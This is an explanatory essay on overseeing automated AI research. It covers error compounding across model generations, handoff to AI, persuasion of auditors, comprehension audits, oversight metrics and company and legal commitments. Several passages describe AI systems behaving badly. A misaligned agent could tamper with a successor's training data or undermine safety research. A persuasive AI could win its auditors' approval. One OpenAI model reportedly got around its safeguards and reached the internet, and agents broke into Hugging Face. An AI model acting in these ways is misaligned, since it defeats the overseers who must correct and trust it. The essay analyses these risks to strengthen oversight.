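chance that the whole chain is sound = (chance that one step is sound)^(number of steps)

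If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that ten steps are all sound is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is about 90 per cent. Each step would need to be sound about 99.5 per cent of the time for a 95 per cent chance that all ten are. Nobody can currently measure the reliability of such a step precisely enough to tell 95 per cent from 99.5.

How long control is likely to last also depends on the speed of research. Engels and colleagues suggest calculating how long it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to a half. If the chance of keeping control is 0.95 at each step, this takes between 13 and 14 steps. That is a little over three years if a company approves a new generation every three months, and just over one year if it approves one every month. At 0.99 per step, it takes 69 steps. A company could take fewer, larger steps,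 but each would be harder to check.

### Shared errors and second chances

The steps probably aren't independent, which can help or hurt. Suppose the only possible failure is a blind spot shared by people and all their tools, which would spoil every step, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it exists. The whole chain is then sound with probability 0.95, much better than 0.60. But if the blind spot does exist, no later checker will find the problem, because they all share it. Independent errors are more common over a long chain, but a later checker has some chance of finding them.

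That chance can make a large difference. Suppose each step goes wrong 5 per cent of the time, and people find and fix some of the errors in time to prevent harm.

| Share of bad steps that people repair in time | Chance that ten steps end well |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Half | 78% |
| Four fifths | 90% |

Repairing four fifths of the bad steps helps as much as making each step five times less likely to fail. It may be easier to achieve, since a company can keep its earlier models to compare with new ones, repeat old tests with new tools, and return to the last system it has reason to trust.

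But a bad system might interfere with the repair. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could pass its faults on to its successor. It could slow or undermine safety research, or tamper with the data and scoring models that shape the successor. People would then repair a smaller share of bad steps just when they needed to repair more. A second chance is therefore most useful if it doesn't depend on the latest system. For example, the people who decide whether to go back could use an older model and records that newer agents can't change.

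### The tool that checks also needs checking

Vaccaro and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2026 review because AI agents did almost all of the work. The agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an agent from a different model family check a larger sample. They warn that these checks were small and that models from different families may still make similar errors. If a tool misread one paper in 20, a check of 30 papers would find no mistakes about a fifth of the time.

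*Atria Dawn* raises the same worry about research agents. They may share assumptions and therefore blind spots, so adding more agents may produce more attempts without widening the search.

The series of checkers can end, though, wherever a tool produces something a person can verify herself. A person could open a paper and compare its number with the agent's, just as the research lead could compare two training problems that a critic claimed were copies. In such cases the tool can be useful without being trustworthy, as long as it finds things worth looking at, and people can use random checks to estimate how much it misses. This works less well for a verdict such as "the new model has no hidden aims", because there is no number to look up.

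### Errors nobody can recognise

People may fail to recognize some mistakes even when a tool points them out. *Atria Dawn* warns that oversight becomes impossible if researchers can't assess even the final outcome of the work. It adds that people's requests are limited by what they know, so they might end up as reviewers who can only say "yes".

One reply is to arrange the work so that a single unrecognised mistake does little damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses a distinction proposed in 2021 by Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind iterated amplification, between high-stakes work, where one bad action could be disastrous, and low-stakes work, where a few bad actions can't cause extreme harm by themselves. In low-stakes work, a system only has to behave well on average while people correct it. For example, if agents tune a small model badly for a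 week, someone will probably notice the poor results and lose only a week. People could let AI do a great deal of this low-stakes research without fully understanding it.

Approving a successor is high-stakes, however, especially if the successor will help to approve the next one. Companies could lower the stakes by giving a new system few powers at first and waiting before they extend them. That reduces the harm an unrecognised error can do, but it sacrifices the speed that made automation attractive.

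### Persuasion in place of information

A tool could also win approval by being convincing instead of right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 6,923 people to test how convincing current systems are. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

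The AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it makes. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

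Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong aims could persuade the people whose job is to audit it. Research agents produce long reports full of specific claims, which is close to the form that was most persuasive in the researchers' experiments.

The participants, though, were members of the public discussing policy and, unlike researchers, had no logs to check. People who already knew more about an issue were somewhat less affected by AI's advantage. AI's influence also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that does little to help someone who has to approve a training run on the day she reads the report.

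The experiment also suggests a remedy, since the limit on length and speed removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters. Kenton and colleagues' word limit on critiques served a similar purpose in training. A company could limit its tools to a few claims at a time, each with its evidence, and have a second system argue the other side. This would give the reader a chance to check the claims, though they could still be false.

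### Handing over deliberately

Some researchers think people should plan for the point at which such checking no longer works. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers, discusses how to prepare for this in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* As AI improves, a company that keeps people involved in every decision falls behind, and sufficiently capable systems become impossible to contain. The paper defines full deference as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage dangers from outside the company and make the strategic decisions.

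Others give more ambitious reasons for handing over to AI. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that AI systems are likely to be more virtuous than people, better at making decisions, and better able to handle the hard choices that come quickly during an intelligence explosion. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that trustworthy systems might soon slow progress down, because they would be alarmed by its speed and better than people at negotiating agreements. These arguments assume that the systems have good aims, which people would need to establish before handing over.

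*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes between giving up the means to restrain AI systems and letting them make the decisions. People could do one without the other. A commenter on the paper points out that someone could be sure that an AI system will obey and never lie, but still not want it to decide everything. The same commenter thinks that people might reasonably stop trying to restrain AI systems despite a serious chance that the systems were plotting against them, if the alternatives were worse.

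That last judgement compares risks. Suppose that if people keep checking everything, there is a 20 per cent chance that a careless rival's AI causes a disaster before anyone can prevent it. Handing over to a trustworthy system would cut this to 5 per cent, but the system may not be trustworthy, and then disaster is certain:

risk after handover = p + (1 − p) × 0.05

where p is the chance that the system is untrustworthy. At 10 per cent, the total risk is 14.5 per cent and handing over is safer. At 20 per cent it is 24 per cent and handing over is more dangerous. The two options are equal at about 16 per cent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more formally. Delegating to a capable system with imperfect aims can be better than relying on a perfectly aligned one that can do little. But the analysis assumes that both sides reason consistently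 and have known preferences, and it acknowledges that AI systems based on neural networks rarely fit this assumption. In practice, nobody can yet estimate p well enough to tell 10 per cent from 20, and a company that fears its rivals has a motive to choose the lower number.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that a handover could sharply increase the chance that people lose control, temporarily or for good. Most of the work of oversight would then come before the handover, in deciding whether a system deserves to be trusted. One way to decide is to use an alignment safety case, a written argument that a system will not pursue extremely harmful actions on its own, even though it could. People would need to test that argument with evidence the system hadn't selected, and someone would need the authority to reject the argument.

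After the handover, people could still reserve some decisions, such as what the research is for and whether a successor may have more power than the current system. They could also have outsiders repeat a random sample of experiments, and keep the ability to shut the system down and return to an older one. If they did these things and learned enough from the sample to know when to shut the system down, they would keep a limited form of meaningful oversight. If the system also chose the sample and explained the results, they would be in charge only in name, like a child king.

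Redwood Research also describes partial deference, in which people trust AI fully on some tasks and keep checking others. It expects this to matter well before people defer to AI on everything. The research lead might let agents tune small models without reading their logs, but still require an independent test and her own approval before any model trains or checks its successor.

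## Whether tools built early can change the transition

Before letting a model check its successor, a research lead can require an independent test only if someone has already built one. In a March 2025 Forethought proposal, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that people should deliberately speed up the development of such tools instead of waiting for general progress in AI to produce them. Their proposal applies differential technological development to particular uses of AI.

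### Which tools, and how to get them sooner

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want applications such as forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps with hard moral questions, which would help people see problems coming. Other applications they want would help people act together, for example by finding a deal that every side prefers to a race, or by inspecting weapons without revealing a country's other secrets. The rest would tackle specific dangers by automating safety research, improving computer security or detecting dangerous viruses early.

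Suppose a company wants to speed up the development of an assistant that warns research leads about bad training decisions. It could start by collecting past decisions that turned out badly, along with the working notes and conversations behind them. It would also need a way to score the assistant's warnings, which would give developers a target and let a model learn quickly. Ought tried something similar when it offered between $200 and $2,000 for each contribution to a dataset of alignment research tasks, partly to guide AI developers towards helping with that work.

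The company could then adapt an existing model by training it further on these examples and adding scaffolding, which is software that divides a task into steps and gives the model tools for each. It could also remove obstacles unrelated to the model's ability, such as a confusing display or the lack of a secure way to read confidential logs. Whoever controls the company's chips could reserve some for improving the assistant. This should matter more as AI does more of the research, because progress on a subject will then depend increasingly on how much computing power it gets.

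Much of this work can proceed without anyone's permission, because a protective technology needs only one willing funder. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that such work meets less resistance than slowing AI down would, since almost everyone welcomes a useful application. But a team without its own chips still has to persuade someone to reserve some for it, and a negotiation tool is no use until both sides agree to use it.

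A work-in-progress note from Forethought suggests that governments could help with grants, prizes and advance market commitments. In an advance market commitment, before anyone has built a system, a government promises to buy access to one with certain abilities, perhaps measured on a benchmark.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should already be focusing on this. Six months later, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours was more cautious. Its *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggested that a few hundred people should work on it, because the field was immature, nobody was sure which work would help, and some of it could do harm.

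### What six months can buy

Suppose the mixed period in AI research lasts 12 months and a tool would normally arrive in month 9, leaving people three months to use it. If its developers finish it six months earlier, people can use it for nine months, three times as long. In a mixed period of 36 months, finishing it six months earlier extends use from 27 months to 33, an increase of less than a quarter.

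The gain is six months in both cases, so it looks better in the short period only as a proportion. Whether that matters depends on the tool. A tool that prevents one bad decision a month would prevent six more in either period. A tool meant mainly to inform one decision, such as whether a model may approve its successor, only has to arrive before that decision. If the decision comes in month 6, a tool that arrives in month 3 would be in time, but one that arrives in month 9 would be too late.

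The calculation also assumes that people use the tool from the day it arrives. An organisation may need several months to check its security, connect it to internal records and teach staff how to use it. The last column assumes this takes four months.

| Mixed period | Tool arrives | Months of use if people start at once | Months of use if they start four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 9 | 3 | 0 |
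| 12 months | Month 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 36 months | Month 9 | 27 | 23 |
| 36 months | Month 3 | 33 | 29 |

With that delay, people never use a tool that arrives in month 9 of the short period. Preparing the organisation in advance would give them three months to use it, even if the developers finished it no sooner.

Early work on a tool can only shorten the wait between models becoming good enough for the job and people using the tool. If no model can do the job before month 5, no dataset or interface will produce a working tool in month 3. A tool that arrives early may also be worse, because it runs on an older model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect early work to speed up the most obviously profitable applications by only weeks or months, and those that are harder to imagine or sell by perhaps years.

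The length of the mixed period is the least certain number in the example. In an October 2025 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs Elicit, guessed that people might have 6 to 12 months between AI reaching human level and becoming superintelligent (far more capable than any person). Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic already rely on agents that still need their help, so the mixed period in AI research has arguably started, and some of the useful months may have passed.

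### What lasts when the model changes

Work on today's tools may be wasted if better models soon replace them. The Forethought appendices give the example of translation software, where deep learning made earlier generations obsolete. But they argue that a short-lived tool can still be worth building if it is available when people face a major challenge.

Early builders can also choose work that doesn't depend on a particular model. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on using AI to help people form accurate beliefs, recommends working on problems that more computing power alone won't solve and that companies have little reason to address. For instance, researchers could test which kinds of argument lead people to the truth on questions that are hard to check.

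The company with the warning assistant could keep several things when it changed models, though it would have to check each of them again.

| What the company has | What it can keep | What it must check with a new model |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset of past decisions and their results | The questions and answers | Whether the model saw the answers in training |
| A record of the old tool's accuracy | The scoring method and a result to beat | How accurate the new tool is |
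| Trained users | Their knowledge of what an unfair comparison looks like | Whether the new tool makes different mistakes |
| A habit of writing down a view before seeing the tool's | The habit | Whether people still think for themselves when the tool is usually right |
| A rule that every large training run needs an independent check | The requirement | Whether the check still finds faults |

The case for starting early is strongest for the dataset, because results take time to arrive. Suppose a company makes eight training decisions a month and records how each turns out, giving it 96 after a year. When a new model comes out, the company can test it on all 96 within a day, provided the model hasn't seen the answers. A company that starts recording only then will need another year to collect as many, however good the new model is. If the mixed period lasts 12 months, the late starter will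 reach 96 just as the period ends.

Rules may also be easier to make early. The Forethought essay suggests that people are more willing to invest in a new method of finding the truth while they still expect it to support what they believe. For example, a company confident in its next model might agree to publish an independent tool's assessment of it, but would have a reason to refuse once it expected a bad one.

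### Whether companies would build the tools anyway

AI companies already have reasons to build some of these tools. Anthropic expects human review of code to become a bottleneck, so it has reason to make review faster, and it has released the testing tool Petri. Outside effort may therefore add little. Forethought acknowledges in its appendices that such effort might only displace work the market would have paid for, and that automation could later make the same work very cheap to reproduce. But companies may take a year or two to fill a gap, and outsiders can choose to build tools that few customers will pay for.

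Elicit has found that such gaps exist and that it is hard to run a business in one. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, observes that organisations like to buy things with clear, measurable benefits. Help with hard-to-check decisions rarely offers such benefits. The market is therefore likely to undersupply some of the tools that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt most want, but for the same reason, a company that tries to supply them will struggle to earn money.

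Public money could fill part of the gap. An advance market commitment would suit a forecasting tool, because a government can count how many of the tool's forecasts come true. It would work less well for a tool that advises on whether a safety argument is sound, since the government would first need a benchmark for good advice.

### Whether the tools speed up capability research

A research tool can also help people do dangerous research. When a reader raised this concern in 2022, Ought replied that a version of Elicit useful enough to affect capability research would also be very useful for safety research. Ought expected the benefits to outweigh the harm and planned to focus on helping safety researchers, though it admitted it wasn't yet doing this very well.

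That reply depends on how much the tool speeds up each kind of research. In the earlier example, a dangerous capability arrives in month 24 and the protection against it in month 36, leaving 12 months without protection. If a tool makes both lines of research a fifth faster, they finish in months 20 and 30, and the unprotected time falls to ten months. If it makes the capability research a fifth faster but the protective research only 5 per cent faster, the unprotected time rises to more than 14 months. With that speed-up in capability research, the tool shortens the unprotected time only if it makes the protective research more than 12.5 per cent faster.

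In this example, a tool can shorten the unprotected time even if it helps capability research somewhat more than safety research. But the tool still brings the danger four months closer, which leaves less time for anything it doesn't speed up, such as passing a law. The speedup to safety research could also easily fall below the break-even point, because safety research has fewer results that a machine can score.

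The Forethought appendices distinguish tools by how close they are to AI research. A negotiation system would affect the pace of AI mainly by attracting investment, which speeds AI up, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which slows it down. The net effect is probably small. Automating one field of research could help automate others, and the appendices would count any resulting acceleration of AI as a downside.

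Tools for checking AI research are close to that second case. An assistant that finds a flaw in a training recipe can improve oversight and may prevent a dangerous mistake, but it also saves the company from wasting months of computing power, which can speed up the next model.

### Whether decision-makers will use them

Stuhlmüller told his audience that getting people to use such tools might be the most important job. This may be hard even at AI companies, where researchers already use agents all day. Those agents save them work, but a tool that recommends delaying a training run slows the company down and costs it money, so its managers may prefer not to have it.

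The reader who questioned Ought raised a similar doubt, writing that important decision-makers rarely seem to care enough about large risks, even those that people can predict and plan for reasonably well, such as pandemics. If ignorance is not the main problem, better forecasts would not help much.

The Forethought essay proposes showing AI companies and governments early on what the tools can do, so that they start investing and preparing. These organisations will probably have the best models first, and will make many of the most important decisions. The essay also favours building a long record of AI answers to important real questions, so that people can see how often the answers were right. Such a record could persuade someone who is undecided, but it is less likely to persuade someone with a financial reason to ignore the advice, unless a rule already requires them to respond to it.

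People can also distrust a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In a discussion of a Forethought article, one reader worried that half the public would see a perfectly fair model as biased to the left and the other half would see it as biased to the right.

Better models may not shorten the time it takes to build trust. Elicit's investor update argues that AI can do little to speed up relationships with customers, so the company should start building them earlier than feels right. This is a good reason to start early even if the software will soon be out of date. An organisation that needs six months to trust a supplier would lose half of a 12-month mixed period if it had never dealt with one before.

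### From Ought to Elicit

Ought began with questions very close to AI oversight. In 2019, it wanted machine learning to eventually help people answer open-ended questions such as "What are the risks in deploying this AI system?" That October, Ought (2019) reported that more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week on its factored cognition experiments.

Ought then turned to building a product called Elicit. In April 2022, Elicit was an assistant for reviewing scientific literature, with about 1,500 users a month. According to Ought's plan from that month, the organization would succeed if Elicit greatly increased the amount of good reasoning in the world and showed how to build a powerful system out of steps that people can understand and supervise. Donors paid for this stage. A page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism,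 lists grants to Ought totaling about $9 million by July 2022.

In September 2023, Ought announced that it had sold the intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, which took on most of Ought's staff (Ought, 2023). The new company is a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for investors while pursuing a stated public purpose. An independent board approved the sale so that Elicit could raise money and grow. The board's three members included Paul Christiano and Cotton-Barratt, who later co-wrote the Forethought proposal. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years.

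When Elicit announced that it had raised $9 million from investors, over 200,000 researchers were using it each month, more than a hundred times as many as 17 months earlier. Some of them worked at OpenAI, a leading AI company, but they may have used it for something other than AI research, such as looking up a medical paper.

Elicit also hoped to influence AI development by example. In October 2023, it planned to show users that they could demand transparency, show other companies how to provide it, and win the support of the labs that make large models. It was betting that this more transparent kind of system would eventually dominate.

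The April 2026 update acknowledges that AI has since advanced fastest where developers can define a score and "let the agents rip". Ought's ideas may have influenced people at AI companies in ways that user numbers don't capture. Elicit still uses those ideas in its own product, but its update gives little reason to think that the leading developers have done the same.

Elicit raised $22 million in February 2025 to expand beyond academia, and by April 2026 it had agreements with about six of the 20 largest drug companies. Its best market was health economics, which includes estimating whether a drug is worth its cost. Elicit chose this field because the questions are important, hard to check and profitable to answer. It acknowledges that much of the work is persuading authorities to accept a drug, and that other fields are more central to managing the arrival of advanced AI. Even so, it hoped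 to join important discussions at government agencies and leading AI companies.

Elicit's history suggests that tools built early can survive, since an organisation that began with donations kept its users through several generations of models. It gives less reason to think they will influence the transition. Seven years after Ought asked about the risks of deploying an AI system, Elicit's main commercial success was in estimating the value of drugs. The experience and revenue may help Elicit return to the original question, but if the mixed period lasts one to three years, a similar detour could take up all of it.

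### The Future of Life Foundation's programme

The Future of Life Foundation, which helps new organisations get started, tried a quicker approach with small pilot projects. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for 12 weeks from July to October 2025 and offered each participant between $25,000 and $50,000 to build tools that help people reason and cooperate. The foundation thought such tools could be decisive in averting existential risk.

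Several of the pilot projects continued after the programme ended, some with the foundation's support, according to a reply in the Forethought discussion. The foundation was considering further fellowships but hadn't decided. The projects' continuation is a good sign, although a project can continue for a long time without anyone relying on it for a decision.

Some of the most ambitious tools were still at the design stage in February 2026, almost a year after Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's proposal. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) described forecasts that anyone could request as easily as a web search, and software for exploring what might follow from a decision. It presented both as potential technologies, to encourage people to build them.

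A related tool had already been used publicly on the social network X, where users can add context to misleading posts and a note appears if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Stuhlmüller reported in his October 2025 talk that X had accepted its first note written by AI. This is useful evidence because readers judged the result rather than the tool's developers. However, correcting a post is far from changing what an AI company or a government does.

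### What a changed decision would look like

User numbers, contracts and surviving projects show that people have a tool, but showing that the tool changed a decision requires knowing what the decision would have been without it.

Suppose the research lead writes on Monday that she will approve a new training recipe. On Tuesday, a tool finds reworded benchmark questions in the training data. She compares them with the benchmark herself and rejects the recipe. A later experiment confirms that the recipe's benchmark gain disappears when those questions are removed. The company has a dated record of her first view, the tool's finding and her change of mind, and evidence that the change was right.

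A colleague might still have found the same problem before the training run started. Even if nobody would have, the tool might have been available by then without any special effort to build it early. The second possibility matters more for Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's argument, because a tool can be very useful even if the effort to build it early made no difference.

For frequent decisions, the company could run an experiment. It might take 200 proposed recipes, have the lead record her initial opinion of each, and give her the tool for a random half. If she changed her mind about 5 of the 100 recipes without the tool and 17 of the 100 with it, the tool would account for about 12 changes. Repeating the disputed trials would show how many of those were improvements. No company can run such an experiment on a rare decision, such as whether to postpone a major model. The best evidence for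 a rare decision would be earlier drafts of it, minutes of the meeting, and accounts from people who had opposed the change.

Neither Elicit's investor update nor Forethought's proposal describes a case that would pass this test. METR's assessment of Anthropic meets part of it. METR used Claude to analyse the company's data, and at least one group of forecasters moved its dates for automated research earlier because of the conclusions. For this to be a documented case, METR would have to identify a finding that its staff would have missed without Claude, and someone at Anthropic or in government would have to show that the finding changed what they did.

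## Rules that slow automation or require human understanding

When a tool saves reviewers time, their company has to decide whether to use that time for closer oversight or for reviewing more work. Suppose a company's reviewers spend 100 hours a week checking 100 changes to its code, and a new assistant cuts the work on each change from an hour to 20 minutes. The company could check the same 100 changes in about 33 hours and use the other 67 to investigate suspicious results. Or it could have its agents make 300 changes a week and have the reviewers work the same 100 hours. It would produce three times as much research, with no more oversight of each change than before.

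Competition pushes companies to spend the time an AI assistant saves on more research rather than on oversight. Suppose the assistant saves ten weeks a year at each of two rival companies. If one spends that time on oversight and the other spends it on research, the first falls ten weeks behind. Neither would fall behind if both spent it on oversight, but neither can count on the other to do so.

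OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how delays can set a company back. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. The company said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls even a six-week delay substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

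A rule that binds every company would remove much of the disadvantage of acting alone. It could require people to show that they understand the research before it continues, or it could slow the research so that checking can catch up.

### Examining the researchers

Bodkin and colleagues found in a study of public code that reviewers were commenting less on each line. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research to find out whether they understand it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Other audits of AI companies examine models, documents and procedures. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes further development conditional on evidence of human understanding.

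The auditors would need the expertise of senior researchers and would spend months inside the company, following its experiments, code and training plans. They would then select "contributions", meaning pieces of work that change the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, or an experiment and the conclusion people drew from it. A contribution might include hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results would answer for all of it. The auditors would choose some contributions at random and others because they were important or showed warning signs, such as a fall in the time people spent reading agents' output.

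Suppose they select the new training recipe from the earlier example, which the research lead has now approved. Before telling her team anything, they read the code, the records of the 600 runs and the notes behind her decision. The team then gets short notice of a meeting, so nobody has time to study for it.

The meeting might last 90 minutes. The lead and her colleagues can use software to find and display a file, but they can't ask AI to analyse it or suggest an answer. The auditors ask why the agents changed the scoring in some runs, whether both recipes got the same amount of tuning, and how the new one could fail. Anyone who learned an answer only after approving the recipe must say so, because the audit tests what people understood when they approved it.

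Bodkin and colleagues set different standards for different subjects. The team needs a thorough understanding of the recipe's design, the software's behaviour and how the research proceeded, and good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. It has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does only as well as the field in general can. At least one person must be able to answer each important question, but different people can answer different questions. When an expert leaves, colleagues who build on that person's work get a fixed period to relearn it, perhaps two months for an important system.

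The auditors then grade the team's understanding. If everyone is vague about a minor data filter, the auditors can give a conditional pass with a deadline for filling the gap. But if the three-point gain depends on a scoring change and nobody can explain why it was made, that gap alone is enough to fail the team.

After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the recipe, including systems for internal use. An executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem, and the pause ends when the auditors confirm the fix. After repeated failures, the research unit would lose its right to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected systems already in use. A team that does not hold the meeting faces the same restrictions until it does. Staff can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

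### What a sample can reveal

Let f be the share of contributions that would fail an audit and n the number of contributions that auditors choose at random. Each audit has a chance of 1 − f of finding no failure, so

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The earlier figure of 17 audits is the number needed for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure when a quarter of contributions would fail. The chance that all 17 miss the problem is 0.75^17, or about 0.8 per cent, while 16 audits give slightly less than a 99 per cent chance of finding it. If auditors spread the 17 audits over three months, they would find the first failure after about three weeks on average, since one audit in four would find one.

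Smaller problems are much easier to miss. With the same 17 audits, the chance of finding at least one failure falls to 83 per cent if a tenth of contributions would fail and to 58 per cent if a twentieth would. A quarter in which audits find no failures is therefore weak reassurance, because this would happen about one time in 20 even if 16 per cent of contributions would fail.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If staff can bluff their way through half of the audits they should fail, the effective value of f drops from 25 to 12.5 per cent, and the chance of finding a failure from 99 to 90 per cent. The audits could therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding even if the auditors were fairly easy to fool, but they are much less suited to catching one dangerous experiment that nobody understood.

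### Objections to the audits

No AI company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature, and they propose a pilot in which a company would respond to problems but wouldn't have to pause its work.

One objection is that nobody fully understands modern AI systems, so nobody could pass the test. The authors reply that their standard covers only what human researchers have traditionally been able to explain about the work. This makes the test achievable but limits what a pass means, because a team could know exactly how it trained a model and still not know whether the model has hidden aims.

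Keeping auditors independent is harder. Internal auditors may face pressure not to hold up a release, and outside auditors may depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues would prohibit conflicts of interest and have a separate board oversee the auditors. The strongest version of their scheme would make outside audits compulsory and stop companies from choosing their own auditor. They admit that few organisations have the necessary expertise, and that most of these rely on companies to grant access voluntarily. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

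The audits could also turn researchers into scapegoats. A manager might demand eight times as much output, then blame an engineer who can't explain it all. Under the proposal, responsibility belongs to the group, a failed audit can't affect anyone's performance review, and executives have to fix the problem. Despite these protections, a researcher whose answers have just stopped a product launch may worry that someone will hold it against her.

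Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't yet replace human understanding because nobody has shown it to be adequate. They think people should have to understand the work until someone makes a strong safety case for doing without them. If the research became too advanced for any expert to follow, every team would fail to meet this standard, and the company would have to stop the research or get someone to lower the standard. Bodkin and colleagues might welcome the stop, but the pressure to lower the standard would be strongest then.

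### Figures that companies could report

Audits take a lot of experts' time, so companies also need signs of trouble that take less time to check. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for automated research. Many track how much AI does or how fast it improves, but a few measure oversight more directly.

| Metric | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Defects that escape review | How many faults reviewers missed, how serious they were, and how long people took to find them | Faults that nobody has found yet |
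| Researchers' time | Whether people spend the hours that agents free on checking or on more research | Whether the people checking understand what they read |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take, and how quickly the list grows | Whether agents keep to the list |

The defect count comes closest to measuring what people want to know, but it arrives late and is easy to misread. If a company finds 20 escaped defects this quarter, up from 10 last quarter, its reviewers may be missing more, or its investigators may have searched harder. A company could also lower its count by not searching for defects.

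Data on time spent on oversight is easier to collect, but a good tool can reduce the hours without reducing the oversight. Permission lists are also fairly easy to compile, but they cover only what a company has authorised, so they would not have included OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. For example, they would worry if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI's work were rising.

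They also propose a test that doesn't require waiting for defects to appear. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment, then check whether the company's normal oversight caught the attempt. Because the testers know about every act of sabotage, they can also count the ones that oversight missed. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated monitoring and reveals little about what people understand. They also point out that none of these metrics includes a level at which research must stop, a gap their audits would fill.

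Some of the figures are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report them confidentially to governments, which might publish only totals for the whole industry.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's rules require work to stop at a level defined by what AI can do, not by what people understand. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" for AI self-improvement if it helps each researcher about as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. That level requires tighter security. "Critical" means fully automated research, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI committed to halting development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its newest strong model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is at the High level.

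Anthropic's threshold is "dramatic acceleration," which Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already reached. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic is above or below a twofold threshold, and under a rule with a numerical threshold, someone has to decide what happens while that uncertainty remains.

On 30 November, Amodei announced steps that don't depend on such a measurement. Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. It presents these steps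 as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so it can drop them if its rivals don't follow.

Anthropic also committed in September to having embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. These evaluators could see which models a company's researchers used, so they could check whether it was keeping to a waiting period. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither commitment includes testing what staff understand, though the same access would make comprehension audits possible.

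### Legal duties and missing information

The law requires less than the companies have promised. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capabilities and limits. The Act is vague about how much understanding is enough, and the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest. The duties also concern the oversight of finished systems, not the research lead's task of supervising a system's development.

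California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, comes closer. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Automated research uses models internally, often months before their release, so a law that covered only public products would apply too late.

A legal duty to understand has precedents. Regulators license nuclear power station operators partly by testing their knowledge, and some rules for drug manufacturing and company accounts make named people responsible for knowing what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these people work with systems whose principles are well known, which isn't true of AI.

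Governments would also need better information to enforce such a duty. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, find that nobody systematically reports how much of the research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much AI's ideas contribute to improvements in new models. They want policies that would work whether progress is fast or slow. They also warn that research agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code and models, so an attacker who took over an agent could subtly influence later models. A company should therefore have to protect its agents as well as supervise them.

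The UK government's AI Security Institute raises similar concerns in its *Technical primer* of 30 November, which warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do and to test safeguards. As AI does more of the work, each generation of models also has more influence on the next. The primer sets out actions that developers could take, and evidence that would help governments and the public follow automated research.

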